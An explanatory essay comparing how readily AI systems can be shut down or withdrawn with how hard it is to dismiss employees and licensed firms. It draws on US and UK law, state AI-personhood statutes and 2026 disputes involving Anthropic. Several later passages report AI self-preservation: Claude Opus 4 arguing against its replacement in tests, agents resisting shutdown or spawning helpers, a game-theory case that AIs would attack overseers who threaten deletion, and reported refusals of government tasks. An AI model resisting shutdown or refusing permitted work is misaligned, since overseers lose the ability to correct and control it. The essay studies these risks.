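# Ways AI systems are easier to dismiss than human employees or firms

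## What makes employees and firms hard to dismiss

Dismissing an AI system means removing it from its work, by stopping one running copy, suspending the model behind it or withdrawing that model for good. Its overseers make this decision. They may be the developer that built the system, the customer that uses it, or a regulator with power over both. Organisations have long experience of removing people and companies that do bad work, and writers on AI often draw on that experience when they ask how humans might keep control of machines. AI systems lack much of what protects employees and firms from dismissal, but they also pose some dangers that employees don't.

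Dismissing a permanent US government employee for poor work takes six months to a year, and sometimes longer, according to GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2015), a review by the auditors who serve Congress. The employee can then appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' cases, or file a grievance, and can go to court if that fails. If a company runs a chatbot on its own servers, an engineer can shut it down by stopping the programs that serve it. The chatbot cannot appeal, though customers may complain and the company that made it may have legal claims.

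### The four steps of a dismissal

A dismissal has four steps: finding a reason, deciding, carrying out the decision and making it last. A problem at any step can keep a bad employee in the job.

Employers have trouble finding a reason to dismiss employees, who know more about their own work than the employer does. Economists call this information asymmetry. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, which applies agency law to AI, points out that the gap often exists because employers hire people for skills they lack themselves. A company that hires an outside engineer because it lacks engineering skill cannot tell whether the engineer followed the safety standards. Employees can also keep their thoughts to themselves and behave better when the manager is in the room. Some have friends at work who are reluctant to testify against them.

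Managers hesitate to dismiss employees even when they have a reason. GAO found that supervisors were less willing to act when they doubted they would have internal support, had little training or worried about legal problems. Many don't use the probationary period for new federal employees, when removal takes much less time and effort. Personnel chiefs told GAO that supervisors often did not know the period was about to end, or had not yet seen the employee do every critical part of the job. In a 1990 GAO survey, about half of the supervisors reported difficulty with the process for poor performers, and 11 percent said they would be unlikely to use it in future. *Promoting Employee Accountability* (2026), a proposed rule from the government's personnel office (OPM) and appeals board (MSPB), cites both figures.

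The dismissal procedure is another obstacle. Federal agencies dismissed around 3,500 employees in 2013 for poor performance, alone or together with misconduct, and most of them were still on probation. Only 280 were removed under chapter 43, the part of the federal code that governs removal for poor performance. Of these, 45 percent appealed, and appeals took 243 days on average. OPM and MSPB cite these figures to argue for quicker removals. A low count also does not prove that bad employees stayed, because the personnel chiefs whom GAO interviewed thought that people left voluntarily more often than agencies dismissed them. Still, a supervisor who has seen a colleague defend one dismissal for eight months may well decide to put up with the next poor performer.

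Employees can get their jobs back even after a dismissal takes effect. During the 43-day government shutdown of 2025, the Trump administration sent layoff notices to roughly 4,200 employees at seven agencies. *'Working People Won'*, a report in Common Dreams, which publishes "progressive opinion" as well as news, recounts how a federal judge in California blocked the layoffs and the workers who had already left then got their jobs back. These were mass layoffs unrelated to poor work, but a tribunal can also reverse an individual dismissal.

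A dismissal can also fail by passing the employee on to another agency. Agencies often settle disputes with employees by removing bad reports from their files and promising neutral references, so the next agency hires them without knowing about the problem. OPM and MSPB, which want to restrict such settlements, report that officials call the result the "Dance of the Lemons". The employee also keeps their skills and contacts, some idea of how the last employer discovered the problem, and the memory of who pushed for the removal.

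Protection against dismissal varies widely by country and job. Most private employees in the United States work "at will", which means their employer may dismiss them for any reason or none, as long as the real reason is not one the law forbids, such as race, sex or retaliation for reporting certain kinds of wrongdoing. Union contracts often add a requirement of just cause. Protections for federal employees are weakening. The Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026) describes a rule of 6 February 2026 that gives holders of certain policy-related career posts different notice and appeal rights from other federal staff. Under the text of OPM's rule, these employees lose both the procedures and the appeals of chapter 75, the code's other main route to removal. *Trump strips job protections from 8,000 federal workers* (Hsu, 2026) reports that President Trump signed an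 order in June moving some 8,000 senior civil servants into a category whose members the government can fire for any reason.

Britain is making employees harder to dismiss. On 1 January 2027, the qualifying period for claiming ordinary unfair dismissal will fall from two years of employment to six months, according to the government's guidance page *Unfair dismissal rights*. Forbes Solicitors' *Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026) identifies the regulations that set this date. The limit on compensation will end the same day. Faegre Drinker's *Unfair Dismissal Reform under the UK Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026) gives the current limit as the lower of 52 weeks' gross pay or £123,543. Protection against discrimination will still start on the first day of work, and Northern Ireland will keep its own law. Since most awards fall well below the limit, removing it will probably matter less than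 shortening the qualifying period, which gives managers less time to decide whether to keep a new employee.

### Licensed firms

A regulated company often needs a licence to operate, and losing it is the closest equivalent to being dismissed. The main federal rule in the United States is section 558(c) of title 5 of the US Code, reproduced in the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act*. Before an agency opens proceedings to withdraw, suspend, revoke or annul a licence, it must tell the licensee in writing which facts or conduct may warrant the action, and give it a chance to show that it complies with the law or to start complying. A firm that applies on time to renew a licence for a continuing activity keeps the old one until the agency makes a final decision.

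A firm can often fix the violation that would justify its removal after the regulator has found it. Federal employees similarly get a period to show acceptable performance before removal under chapter 43. The rule giving firms notice and a chance to comply has exceptions for willful violations and for cases where public health, interest or safety requires otherwise. Under *Opportunity for compliance*, from the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), an official normally sends the licensee a written notice first, but may skip it when alleging, with supporting reasons, that the violation was willful or that the public interest demands it. The notice rule therefore slows action against a careless firm more than action against a dangerous one, if the agency can already tell which it is dealing with.

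A regulator often cannot prove that a firm should lose its license, because the firm knows its own books and factory floor better than any inspector. The firm also has money for lawyers, who may persuade a court to suspend the revocation while the case runs. Its customers can protect it even more than its knowledge or its lawyers do. A regulator that wants to close the only water company in a town has to find another supply first. If the regulator does close a firm, the managers may set up again under a new name.

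### What dismissing an AI system can mean

Dismissing an employee removes one person, but it is less obvious what dismissing an AI system would remove. The system is based on a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, and they determine how the system responds to input. The model is the whole trained system, as defined by its weights. To use a model, someone loads its weights onto computers and starts an instance, which is one running copy with its own conversation or task. A popular model may have many thousands of instances running at once.

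Each instance uses its context as short-term memory. The context contains its instructions, the conversation so far, any documents it has opened and the results of its own actions. Once the instance ends, nothing of it remains unless someone has kept a record. A developer can keep a saved state, which stores the weights, the context and the surroundings (files, tools, accounts), and restart the run from that point, which no employer can do with an employee.

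Dismissal can accordingly take several forms.

| Form | What stops | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Ending an instance | One conversation or task | The model, its other instances, and whatever the instance wrote or sent |
| Suspending a model | Every instance under the overseers' control | The weights, ready for a restart |
| Withdrawing a model | Its use in work, for good | The weights in storage |
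| Deleting the weights | Any new run from those files | Copies that other people hold |

Which form of dismissal is enough depends on where the fault lies. If an instance went wrong because of a misleading document in its context, ending that instance may be enough. If the fault is in the weights, every other instance has it too, so ending one does about as little as sending one worker home when the whole shift had the same bad training. Overseers also differ in what they can do. A customer can end the instances it runs and stop paying, but a customer who rents access to a model over the internet cannot delete the weights because it never holds them. If the developer has published the weights for anyone to download, even the developer cannot withdraw every copy.

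### Where the comparison comes from

The idea that software workers would be easier to manage than human ones predates chatbots. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) wrote about emulations, which are software models of particular human brains accurate enough to do those people's jobs. Nobody has built one, but much of the paper is about what an employer could do with a worker who exists as a file, and that part applies to other software too.

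Shulman suggests that an employer could get more productive work from an emulation by saving its state regularly, finding a moment when it was rested and sharp, starting a copy from that moment for each short task, and deleting the copy afterwards. The same method could produce workers with trusted motives. All copies of a saved state begin with the same loyalties, so the employer can put some through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations, observe their software directly, and apply the findings to the rest. Experience might still change a copy's values, so Shulman proposes replacing each copy after a short while with a fresh one from the same saved state. He would also have treaty inspectors return to an earlier state at regular intervals, so that a country could let them in without fearing that they would use what they had learned to attack it.

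Testing and observation help with finding a reason for dismissal, and replacement helps with carrying it out. But the scheme depends on the emulations accepting deletion. Shulman's do so because they put the aims of their group above their own survival, and he expects that self-concerned ones "would prefer to escape". He also saw that billions of copies with the same motives could staff an army or a police force for a permanent tyranny, a danger that no single employee poses.

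The economist Robin Hanson, in *Shulman On Superorgs*, doubted that the gains would outweigh the drawbacks. He argued that shared values are hard to maintain because nobody knows that a mind's values sit in a small, separate part that could be copied and checked. When the parts of a large system adapt to different local conditions, their values may diverge, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of resources. Using brief copies of one central mind would also hold back innovation. Copies that adapt to different tasks may be impossible to merge again, and the single version that does best on average may be much worse at each task than a specialist. Hanson thought that property rights, contracts and trade would supply most of the coordination with fewer resources. For example, an emulation could agree before its creation to start with certain resources and to end when it could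 no longer pay its expenses.

Hanson was arguing about the shape of a future economy, and only part of the objection applies to dismissal. The drawback of brief copies still applies, because overseers who restart a system from a clean state lose whatever it had learned on the job. The more useful that experience is, the less they will want to restart. His alternative applies poorly, because a contract of this sort needs a worker that owns something it can lose, and today's AI systems own nothing.

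Overseers have more ways to influence a trained model than an employer has to influence staff. An employer influences people mostly through what they see and hear, such as a pay offer, a warning or a good argument, and a clumsy attempt is hard to take back. A developer controls everything in an instance's context and can try a thousand versions of an instruction on a thousand instances, none of which has any record of the others. Schools and companies also try to shape how people learn, with uneven results. A developer chooses the training data and the reward for each action, then checks the outcome across millions of situations. The developer can also intervene in the computation while the model runs. Doing the same to a person would require electrodes in the brain and would be a crime. Research on these methods is also faster, because an experimenter can restore a model to exactly the same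 state after each trial.

The obvious objection is jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to break its developer's rules. One reply is that a jailbroken model is still under control, but the user's rather than the developer's, since the user steers it by the same means the developer did, only later. That seems accurate, but it offers overseers little reassurance. They need to know whether they control the system themselves, and a method of control that anyone can use is a weaker safeguard than one only they can use.

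Kolt is more pessimistic about the comparison with human agents. Law and business control such agents mainly through incentives, monitoring and enforcement. Incentives work on people who want money, and AI agents by default do not want it. A developer could make an agent care about its own resources, but that would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to solve. Often, too, the problem is a lack of competence, which incentives can't fix, as when a customer-service agent misstates company policy in response to an unfamiliar question. Monitoring is hard because AI agents work quickly and at large scale. It is also awkward to ask people to check a system that the company bought because it does better than people. Other AI systems can do some of the checking, but they are open to the same failures.

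For enforcement, Kolt lists ending the relationship, legal penalties, and informal sanctions such as a damaged reputation. Fines, prison and disgrace work only on someone who minds them, whereas dismissal removes an AI agent whether or not it has anything resembling a stake in its job. Dismissing a person also warns others, an effect that may be lost with AI agents. Kolt cautions against giving AI agents such a stake, because an agent built to value its own freedom would have an incentive to resist being shut down.

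Kolt is more hopeful about finding a reason for dismissal. AI agents can automatically keep detailed records of their actions. Their developers know the architecture and training data, and can read the reasoning an agent writes out before a decision, although that text may not reflect what actually drives its behaviour. Researchers can also run experiments that would be unacceptable with employees; one team built deceptive models to test whether safety measures would work on them. Most of this helps only the developer. Kolt notes that outsiders get only limited information about how the leading companies design and test their systems, so a customer or regulator may be no better placed to find a reason than a company that cannot check its own engineer.

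He also doesn't assume that overseers can carry out a dismissal. An agent may be doing work that is too disruptive to stop, which is also what protects the water company, or it may be able to resist the shutdown. It may also have started other agents to help with its task, as the early program AutoGPT could, and these keep running if an overseer stops only the original.

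## AI systems have no legal claims, but their makers do

Courts and tribunals protect employees and firms from dismissal because both are legal persons. A legal person is a human or an organization, such as a company or a city, that can hold rights and duties, own property and sue. In American law, an AI system is something a legal person owns or rents.

A model has no contract with the people it works for. The contract is between the developer and the customer, and if the customer breaks it by leaving early, only the developer can claim the money owed. Nobody owes the model notice either, since the federal notice rule for licences protects the licensee and a model can't hold a licence. Nor does the model get a hearing. An investigator may well want to ask it why it deleted a customer's files, but no rule requires anyone to ask or to consider the answer. A dismissed model cannot sue to be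 reinstated, because a plaintiff has to be a legal person with an injury of its own (lawyers call the second requirement standing).

Federal supervisors who want to remove poor performers fear legal trouble from them. A manager who wants to remove a chatbot need not fear legal trouble from the chatbot itself, but may face it from the chatbot's developer and the firms that have built products on it.

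### State laws on AI personhood

Several American states have passed laws saying that AI systems are not legal persons. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, which counts at least nine states where legislators have introduced or passed such measures. It lists Tennessee's bill as pending, but FastDemocracy, a site that tracks legislation, records a House vote of 93 to 2 and shows that the bill became Public Chapter 781 on 28 April 2026.

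The Tennessee sponsors had wanted a broader law that also excluded machines from the legal meaning of "life" and "natural person", but the Senate narrowed the text on 6 April. According to Legilist's *SB 837*, the amended version only clarifies that "person" in the Tennessee Code does not include artificial intelligence, an algorithm, software, hardware or any type of machine.

| State | Status | Last known step |
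|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Law | Passed in 2022 |
| North Dakota | Law | Passed in 2023 |
| Utah | Law | Passed in 2024; a court challenge is pending |
| Tennessee | Law | Public Chapter 781, 28 April 2026 |
| Oklahoma | Bill | House vote of 94 to 2 in March 2026; on the list for a further floor vote, 21 April |
| Ohio | Bill | Introduced in the 2025–26 session |
| Missouri, South Carolina, Washington | Bills | Pending in June 2026 |

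Oklahoma's bill may have stalled, since Legilist's *HB 3546* lists no action after 21 April. The bills in Missouri, South Carolina and Washington take their definitions from Utah's law and share a list of eleven kinds of thing that can't be persons. Washington's bill lists AI alongside weather and astronomical objects. Its sponsor introduced it after voters in Everett gave the Snohomish River legal rights, so AI was hardly his main concern.

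Other sponsors were concerned about liability and company boards. In Tennessee House GOP's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), the two Tennessee legislators pointed to AI-powered robots that companies had appointed as chief executives. Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026) reports that Cody Maynard, who sponsored the Oklahoma bill, said AI should have no more rights than a hammer. He also wanted to stop companies from blaming accidents on their software.

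The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* is much more detailed. As introduced, it would bar AI systems from owning property, marrying, or serving as an officer, director or manager of a company. Anything an AI system earned or made would belong to the person responsible for it. The system could not be held liable, so its owner or user would be liable for harm and its developers for defects. Owners would have to supervise any system that could affect people's welfare, and owners or developers would have to report incidents involving death, serious injury or major property damage. The supervision and reporting duties would help overseers find a reason to dismiss a system, which a bare definition of "person" doesn't do.

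Ohio's bill would also ban AI systems from holding company office and void any such appointment. This matters because a company is a legal person, so an AI system that ran one could spend the company's money on lawyers to fight its own removal, even if no court had recognised the system as a person. The bill would do less to stop a human director from signing whatever the system recommends.

For now these laws mostly confirm what was already true. People in Idaho, for example, could switch off a chatbot before the state passed its statute. The laws would matter if someone asked a state court to treat an AI system as a person, because the statute would settle the question. But it wouldn't settle it for federal law or for other states, and the legislature can repeal it. The Regulatory Review objects that none of the measures expires or requires a review if the science of machine consciousness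 changes.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to suspend all access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order took both models out of service the same day. It arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government cited national security and used export controls, which limit the technology that foreigners may receive.

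CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order did not require a general shutdown. Anthropic left its other models available but disabled these two for every customer because it saw no other way to be sure of complying. A narrower shutdown would have required sorting users by nationality. Anthropic received the order on a Friday evening and said that hundreds of millions of people had access to the recalled model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note on the order, advised AI companies to consider whether they needed internal controls for sorting users this way.

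The reported cause was a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and not misconduct by the model. The government's letter gave no details, and Anthropic had received only verbal evidence. Anthropic understood that the method consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and that this had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without any bypass.

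Anthropic also objected to the standard the government seemed to be applying. Before launch, testers from the company, the US and UK governments and private organisations had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. The company had said at launch that narrower jailbreaks were probably unavoidable for any developer, and it relied on monitoring to catch people who used them. If one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, it argued, no leading company could release a new model. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent, fair statutory process based on technical facts.

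All of this is Anthropic's account, given when it had just lost its newest products, and the government may have seen more in the finding than the company did. Still, the government soon lifted the controls, according to a second Anthropic statement reported on 1 July in MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic traced the order to a report that Amazon researchers had found a way to bypass the safeguards. Fable 5 would return gradually, while Mythos 5 was cleared for US organisations only, with wider access still to be agreed.

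The suspension lasted less than three weeks, several months less than it takes to remove a permanent federal employee. Neither model had any procedure to go through. Anthropic, although a legal person, also got little procedure, because it learned of the order only when it had to obey it. Licensed firms usually get notice and a chance to comply, but there is an exception for public safety, so even a licensed firm might have fared no better. Anthropic could still argue its case afterwards and work to restore access, which it did for its own commercial reasons. The models could return quickly because their weights still existed. This also makes a mistaken suspension easier to reverse than a mistaken firing, since a fired employee may have found another job.

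### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon has lasted much longer. The company held a $200 million contract and was the first leading AI developer to put models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic later told a court that it had agreed to drop every other restriction, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

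On 27 February 2026 President Trump and Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. On 3 March Hegseth formally found that Claude posed a supply-chain risk, the danger that a supplier might tamper with what it sells to the government. The department's chief information officer ordered all Anthropic products removed from the department's systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in work for the department. The department relied on section 4713 of title 41 and section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, and this choice of statutes later decided the outcome.

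The department also wanted Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months during the handover. Anthropic told the court that this made no sense if the product was dangerous enough to ban contractors from using it at once, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Pentagon had to find a replacement first because Claude was deeply embedded in military systems and those of other suppliers. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, later said it had been a mistake to rely on a single model, whichever company made it. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), on a site that reposts news, cites a CNBC report that the military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks broke down.

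Anthropic sued on 9 March, five days after it received formal notice. It had to file in two courts because each statute has its own route for challenges. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco granted it an injunction on 26 March. On 8 April, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* contrasts Lin's critical 43-page ruling with the appeals court's four-page one. The appeals judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war. They agreed to decide quickly, but the removal could continue in the meantime.

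In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin held the designation under section 3252 unlawful for two reasons. The statute covers sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", which doesn't describe a company that openly enforces limits in its own contract. She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, which the First Amendment forbids. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reports that the Pentagon kept seeking work with Anthropic after the designation, which Lin thought inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage.

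So the court protected the company from punishment for its speech, but not Claude's place in government work. In the parallel case, Anthropic complained that the designation branded it a threat to national security and did more damage than an ordinary termination of its contract. A customer who simply prefers another supplier can usually leave when the contract allows, and the supplier's right to free speech does not entitle it to keep selling to that customer.

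The Pentagon responded by continuing to move work away from Anthropic. On 10 September, Michael told reporters that the company was still a supply-chain risk under the other statute. About 90 percent of classified work had already moved to other companies' models, and he expected the rest to follow by the end of the month, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Work on Maven, a system the military runs with the software company Palantir, had moved months earlier. Michael said that users there preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude. Michael had an incentive to say so, and an official who spoke to Vincent anonymously was less satisfied. The official pays for Claude at home and does in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems. The official attributed the difference to missing tools, such as the ability to build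 agents.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, and that its motive made no difference. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not do work the Pentagon considered necessary and authorised by contract. On the speech claim, the court found that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract dispute, not Anthropic's public statements.

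Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, concluding that the statute requires some intent to subvert or deceive because "manipulate" appears alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce". She warned that the majority's reading would let the government exclude any contractor that enforces lawful restrictions the government dislikes. National Law Review suggests that even the power to push a software update, or to cut off a customer who has stopped paying, might now count as a risk. If so, the government can use this statute to dismiss almost any software supplier without finding that the software did anything wrong.

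Claude's behaviour came up in court mostly as evidence against its maker. At the hearing in May, Katsas called the model unpredictable and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The majority later cited occasions when Claude had supposedly refused government tasks, although Anthropic had since fixed those problems, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes. A federal employee with the same record would have had a period to show acceptable performance, and correcting the refusals would have counted in their favour.

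Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. One of its complaints is that Hegseth did not give it the notice and chance to respond that the statute provides. According to the petition, the majority treated this as harmless because hearing from Anthropic first would not have changed the decision. The government urged the court on 18 November to refuse the request (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, since it had reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018. The same day, Michael said on CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk.

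### How other people's claims slow a dismissal

Who holds a claim depends on who dismisses the AI system. When a developer withdraws its own model, no other owner can object, and customers have only what their contracts give them, perhaps a refund or a period of notice. When a customer stops using a model, the developer may be able to claim unpaid fees. The developer's claims are strongest against a government, the overseer with the widest reach. If a government removes a model, the developer can invoke statutes and the Constitution.

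A maker's legal claims can also be stronger than an employee's. An at-will employee would have little to sue over if the employer preferred somebody else, while Anthropic had lawyers in two courts within a week. It also had support that few dismissed employees get. Its supporters filed 15 briefs in the Washington case, and the Clearinghouse's record of it includes submissions from four technology trade associations, 149 former judges, retired senior officers, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google. The company's size did not always help it, however. The appeals court doubted the damage to its reputation because investors reportedly valued it at over $900 billion, more than before the ban.

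Yet the lawsuits seem to have barely slowed the Pentagon. The San Francisco injunction left the section 4713 designation in place, and the Washington court let the removal go ahead. The six-month handover had more to do with finding and installing replacements than with the lawsuits. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer observe that the government needed to win only once. When an agency has two legal grounds for a dismissal, the developer has to defeat both to stop it.

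Litigation can still affect the decision itself. Michael was ready to fight for most of a year, with the support of the president and the defense secretary. A smaller agency that read Lin's ruling might decide to tolerate a mediocre model until the contract ran out, much as GAO's supervisors put up with poor performers. If the Pentagon ever lost in Washington, the San Francisco ruling would be an obstacle, because Anthropic could then seek to have its name cleared altogether. That would make Anthropic an eligible supplier again, though the Pentagon would still have to want Claude.

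A defense contractor may have built Claude into its own product, or bought a tool without knowing that Claude runs inside it. The ban covers the use of Anthropic products in performing a federal contract, and National Law Review asks whether that includes an accounting or personnel system that supports the work only indirectly. Firms across the industry have received requests to certify that they do not use Claude. Some may drop it entirely rather than work out which uses are banned, so one customer's decision could end Claude's use in work that customer never controlled. Other contractors have a reason to resist, since replacing Claude may mean missing a deadline or breaking a promise to someone else. Contractors cannot represent the model in court, but they can sue over their own losses if they have a claim.

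An employer who fires a person usually has to deal with that person and perhaps a union, while an overseer who removes a widely used model may have to deal with its maker and thousands of businesses, all with their own contracts. To prepare, the overseer can keep a second supplier ready, as the Pentagon now says it will, and write into its contracts that it may stop using a model at any time and for any reason. A developer can reserve a similar right to withdraw a model in its terms with customers. These precautions work well against contract claims, but no contract term lets a government punish a company for its opinions.

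### Lawsuits that seek to stop new models

Third parties can also sue for a halt that the developer does not want. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court, asking a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. The plaintiffs are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Their complaint rests on California's unfair competition law and cites cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own warnings about catastrophe, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*.

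The groups have to show standing, as Anthropic did. They say the companies' models have forced them to divert money and staff from other work to deal with the harm. Anthropic could point to cancelled contracts, a more familiar kind of loss. According to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*, the plaintiffs also argue that the companies have created a public nuisance, an old legal ground for stopping activities that endanger public health.

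Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* explains that the suit concerns future models, so even a complete victory would leave existing products running. A victory would resemble a hiring freeze more than a firing. It could make later dismissals harder in one respect, because an overseer who wants to remove a faulty model often needs a newer one to replace it.

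The remedy would also be difficult to supervise. The plaintiffs want the halt to last until the companies prove that humans control the technology, according to UA.News' *US lawsuit seeks to halt development of new AI models*, which relays an Al Jazeera report. Phil Aronyanu, who directs the Irreplaceable Education Fund, said an effective pause must define which work has to stop, how anyone would check, and what happens to companies that break the rules. He wants government inspectors with the power to halt prohibited work. A court can see whether a company has obeyed an order to take a product off the market, but judges don't visit the data centres where training happens.

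State governments have brought similar cases. Florida sued OpenAI in June over harm to children and asked the court in September to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. In October eight states filed suits seeking financial penalties and an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure they follow human values. After Florida's request, OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had paused training of its most capable models until it had more safeguards. No court had ordered it to, and Florida's motion was still pending in November.

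## Whether AI systems should stay without protection

Lawmakers in Idaho and Tennessee have denied AI systems legal claims of their own, which helps anyone who may need to dismiss a system. There are two main arguments against denying them rights. One is that a capable system without rights has more reason to fight its overseers. The other is that some AI systems may come to matter morally, in which case erasing their memories, copying them, deceiving them in tests and reading their internals could wrong them.

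### The safety argument

Salib and Goldstein (2026) make the safety argument in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a law review article about artificial general intelligence (AGI). They define AGI as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work and can carry out long plans on its own. They expect the goals of such systems to differ somewhat from their owners' goals, because nobody knows how to set an AI's goals reliably.

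A developer owns its AI system and may delete or retrain it. The developer also has good commercial reasons to do so, since a system whose goals overlap with the developer's by 40 percent is worth much less than a replacement with 80 percent overlap. A system that can predict human behavior will expect this, and it has a reason to resist because shutdown or retraining would stop it from reaching its goal. Resisting the developer alone would achieve little, because police, courts and perhaps soldiers would side with the developer. The system therefore has a reason to disable all of them, and humans who foresee this have a reason to act first.

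Anthropic has seen milder behaviour of this kind in tests. In fictional scenarios where Claude Opus 4 faced replacement, it argued for its continued existence, especially when the new model did not share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but when the scenario offered none, it behaved in ways Anthropic found misaligned and concerning. This is evidence that a model may act to prevent its own retirement, but hardly evidence that a model would start a war to do so.

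Salib and Goldstein model the conflict as a prisoner's dilemma, with humans as one player and AIs as the other. Each player does better by attacking, whatever the other does, yet both would do better if neither attacked. They define a human "attack" as anything that keeps the AIs from pursuing their goals, including shutdown, retraining and total control, so permanently dismissing a system counts as one.

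| | Humans attack | Humans hold back |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | AIs 1,000, humans 1,000 | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs hold back | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | AIs 3,000, humans 3,000 |

The numbers are arbitrary, but their order matters. If humans attack, AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans hold back, AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. AIs do better by attacking in both cases, and the same is true for humans, so each side ends up with 1,000 when both could have had 3,000. Threatening the AIs with punishment wouldn't help, because a system that already expects to be deleted has nothing more to lose.

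Salib and Goldstein think the obvious remedy, a right for AIs not to be switched off, deleted or given new goals without their consent, would fail on its own. Developers could still make a system work only for them, though they would have to treat it less badly. Suppose that under this right, an AI that obeys gets 1,500 from its work and humans get 3,500. The AI prefers obeying to attacking, which would bring it 1,000, and humans prefer using the AI to leaving it alone, which would bring them 3,000. So there is peace, but it depends on the exact numbers. If there were only 3,999 to divide instead of 5,000, no division would keep the peace. The AI would still need more than 1,000 to obey, which would leave humans with less than 2,999. Humans would then do better to leave the AI alone, and the AI would then do better to attack.

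AIs would also have reason to doubt that the right would last. Humans give something up each time they honour it, and if AIs are getting stronger, humans may want to repeal it and attack them while they still can.

Salib and Goldstein argue that trade works better because both sides gain from it. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing power to use as it likes. No court could enforce a promise not to destroy humanity, since there might be no court left after a breach, but courts enforce small bargains every day. If each trade earns each side 3 points, each has 5,001 points after 1,667 trades, more than it could get by attacking.

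This sum ignores that the players may value later trades less. Salib and Goldstein expect that including this would generally just mean more trades before cooperation became the better choice. But if each trade counts for 0.1 percent less than the one before, the total never rises above 3,000, and attacking remains the better choice. Their case is stronger if there are billions of trades a year, because the discount on each one would be tiny. The prospect of dismissal weakens it, because a system that expects its owner to withdraw it next year has few trades to look forward to. *Nothing Lasts Forever* (2026), an article on how companies cope with model retirements, cites an estimate that models' working lives have shrunk from 18–24 months to 6–12.

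Another objection is that humans may have nothing to sell once AIs do everything better. Salib and Goldstein answer with comparative advantage, the principle that it can be worth hiring someone who is worse at a job than you are. Their example is a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She hires an accountant for $300, because half an hour of her own time is worth $500. In the same way, an AI that was short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers even if it could do the work better itself. But if it were short of energy, it would do better to take the power stations and let people starve than to trade with them, because people need energy to live.

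Even if trade benefits both sides, each will still attack if it expects the other to. Salib and Goldstein accept this, and think that granting rights would help by showing the AIs that humans intend to cooperate. They also limit the argument to moderately powerful systems, because humans can reliably control weaker ones, such as GPT-4, and an AI of unlimited power would have no need to trade. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and it is harder to say which group the newest systems belong to.

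### What these rights would do to dismissal

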